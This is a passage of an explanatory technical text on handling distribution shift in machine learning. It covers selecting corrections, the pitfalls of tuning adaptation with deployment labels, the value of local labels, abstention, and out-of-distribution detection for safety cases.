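The measurements are the number of examples, the number of input dimensions, the imbalance between labels, the imbalance between attribute values, how often the label and attribute agree, and how easily a model can detect the attribute. The team can therefore choose a correction for a new dataset without first training any candidate models on it.

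Jiang and Teney trained the selector on 80% of the CelebA datasets and tested it on the rest. These results are for ResNet18, a standard image network.

| How the method was chosen | Average worst-group error |
|---|---|
| Always standard training | 57.8% |
| At random | 53.4% |
| Always the method with the best record on the selector's training datasets | 51.3% |
| Always undersampling, the best single method in hindsight | 49.8% |
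| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7% |
| Perfect choice for each dataset | 44.9% |

A team that committed to one method in advance would have scored 51.3%, so the selector achieved just over half of the possible improvement. The selector also worked on photographs of cats and dogs, although it had learned only from faces. Its error on those photographs was 39.0%, compared with 40.1% for the best single method and 36.4% for a perfect choice.

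A decision tree did almost as well as the neural network on CelebA, at 48.1%, and people can read its rules:

- If the imbalances are severe and the dataset is not too small, use undersampling.
- If the imbalances are large but there are few examples, use logits adjustment.
- If the imbalances are relatively large and there are plenty of examples, GroupDRO is also useful.
- If the imbalances are mild, use standard training or oversampling.

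Dataset size matters because undersampling would leave only 200 of the 1,000 X-rays in the example, which may be too few, but would leave 20,000 if there were 100,000.

These rules are at most a starting point for a shortlist. Jiang and Teney tested only tasks with two labels and an attribute with two values, and most of the imbalances were artificial. They did not test a safety-critical application, and they name real-world mismatches such as those in WILDS as a crucial next step. The selector can't recommend augmentation, recalibration or domain adaptation, because its training didn't include them. The average worst-group error of 47.7% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, and is far too high for a medical or driving system.

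### Tuning can undo the benefit

Most corrections have settings, such as how strongly to match features or when to stop training. Domain adaptation is meant for teams without deployment labels, yet researchers commonly use these labels to choose the settings. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined the code for 35 papers and found that 33 used deployment labels this way. Six papers described choosing settings without them, but the code for five of the six used them anyway.

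Musgrave and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained many models with different adaptation methods and settings, then used label-free scores to choose among them. One score, information maximisation, is

IM = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The score is high when a model is confident about each image but gives varied answers overall. Deep embedded validation (DEV) instead estimates deployment error by weighting errors on the training distribution. Soft neighbourhood density, which Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, proposed because earlier scores worked poorly, rewards models that place deployment images in dense clusters.

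The table averages their results over 11 adaptation tasks, such as moving from artwork to product photographs. They first discarded models that did poorly on the training distribution, except when choosing with labels.

| How they chose the method, settings and stopping point | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deployment labels | 83% |
| Information maximisation | 69% |
| Deep embedded validation | 68% |
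| Soft neighbourhood density | 3% |

An uncorrected model averaged about 72% on these tasks, although on different images, so choosing without labels appears to have cancelled the whole benefit of adaptation. The 83% is somewhat inflated, because the model was chosen for having the best accuracy on those same images. Even so, the 14-point loss from choosing without labels is much larger than typical differences between adaptation methods.

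Soft neighbourhood density failed badly because it gives a high score to a model that puts every image in one cluster. Information maximisation could favour the wrong model in medicine. If 5% of patients are sick, a perfect model scores 0.29 bits, but a model that confidently flags half the patients as sick scores 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

The loss was smaller when the team had already chosen an adaptation method. For the minimum class confusion method, choosing the settings with DEV lost 3.3 points on average. For adversarial feature matching, choosing them with information maximisation lost 9.3 points, more than the roughly eight points the method gained with well-chosen settings. The loss also varied widely between tasks, so a team couldn't rely on the average. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) later compared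 eight label-free scores on a million saved models, and observed that most papers it discussed still used deployment labels to choose models.

### What local labels are worth

Musgrave and colleagues argue that a team with any deployment labels should train on them. A safety-critical system needs deployment labels for testing anyway, so the team has to decide whether to collect more. Amoukou and colleagues' experiments on entropic projection alignment give an idea of how much these labels add. The researchers improved an existing model in three ways: with additional labelled data from the training distribution, with the same data weighted to resemble deployment, and with labelled deployment data on the same calibration budget.

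| Mismatch | Extra training data, unweighted | Extra training data, weighted | Labelled local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | 24.2% | 24.5% | 26.6% |
| Inputs and label frequencies change | 4.2% | 6.2% | 49.7% |
| Different US states or years | 12.9% | 13.9% | 27.4% |

The figures are average relative improvements in performance. The first two rows cover the cases where the mismatch did the most harm, and the last row covers census data where the mismatch increased the error by 0.14 to 0.24.

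Local labels added little when only the inputs changed, but they improved the model eight times as much as weighting did when the label frequencies changed too. That comparison may exaggerate the need for labels, because the researchers raised the frequency of positive cases from 20% to 50%, and the odds correction for label shift might have partly fixed that change. On the census data, which is closer to what a team would meet in practice, local labels improved the model about twice as much as weighting did.

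Weighting was more useful with a simple linear model. Under harmful shifts, it improved results substantially, while extra unweighted data helped little or not at all, as expected from Shimodaira's argument about overly simple models. All of these experiments used tabular data, so they don't show how much local labels would add for images.

A modest labelled sample can also be enough to show whether a correction works, if the team tests the old and corrected models on the same cases. Only the cases where exactly one model is right affect the comparison. Suppose the correction fixes 30 errors and introduces 15 among 500 local cases, raising accuracy by three points. If both models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 5% of the time. The team should not use these 500 cases to choose the settings, because the chosen settings would then look better than they are.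 It should also examine the 15 new errors, since they may be more dangerous than the 30 that were fixed.

### When no correction is good enough

If every shortlisted correction fails its test, the team can still limit where it uses the model. In the ageing hospital example, excluding patients over 70 would reduce the error from 10.8% to 6.9% among the remaining 70% of patients. The hospital already records age, so it can enforce this limit without a detector. Doctors would have to diagnose the other 30% of patients without the model.

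Abstention is more selective, because the model declines only the cases it is unsure about. It needs a confidence threshold, which the team should set on one labelled local sample and test on another. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 new cases that it accepts, the team can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 1%. This follows from the same 3/n rule that applies to truck deaths. The bound no longer holds if the mix of cases changes.

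Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such changes during use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how it can support a safety case. A manufacturer's claims about a car hold only within the car's operational design domain, and a detector can provide evidence that the car is still inside it. When the car leaves, the detector can trigger a fallback, such as driving with reduced performance. The detector's records can also show when the manufacturer should retrain the model and revise the safety case.

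A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can't show that the model is right about familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain, and a rare European sign lies inside the domain but is scarce in the training data. The detector might flag either. But the sign reader may have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data, and the detector is unlikely to flag that one.

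Detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited benefit when most errors occur on familiar ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the model errs on half of those and on 2% of the rest, for a total of 248 errors. A detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones would flag 590 inputs, 495 of them familiar. If errors are as common among the flagged familiar inputs as among the others, the model would still make about 191 errors on the 9,410 inputs it accepts. The error rate would fall from 2.5% to 2.0%. Even a perfect detector could not bring it below 2%, because the model would still err on 2% of familiar inputs.

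Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, as when a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings enters one with a black ceiling. Too many alarms about harmless inputs slow the system and lead operators to distrust it. Missed detections are usually more dangerous, and are most likely when a new object looks much like a familiar one. A detector must also be fast enough for the system to respond, but very few papers report running times, and even fewer report the longest time a detector might take.

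A team can't be sure that the unfamiliar examples it uses to test a detector are typical. If the detector is based on a foundation model, its pretraining data may even have included those examples. Hodge and colleagues report that when tests reveal conditions that the training data covers poorly, safety engineers currently narrow the operational design domain or reduce what the model has to do. The manufacturer can widen the domain again once it has collected labelled examples of those conditions and tested the retrained model on them.
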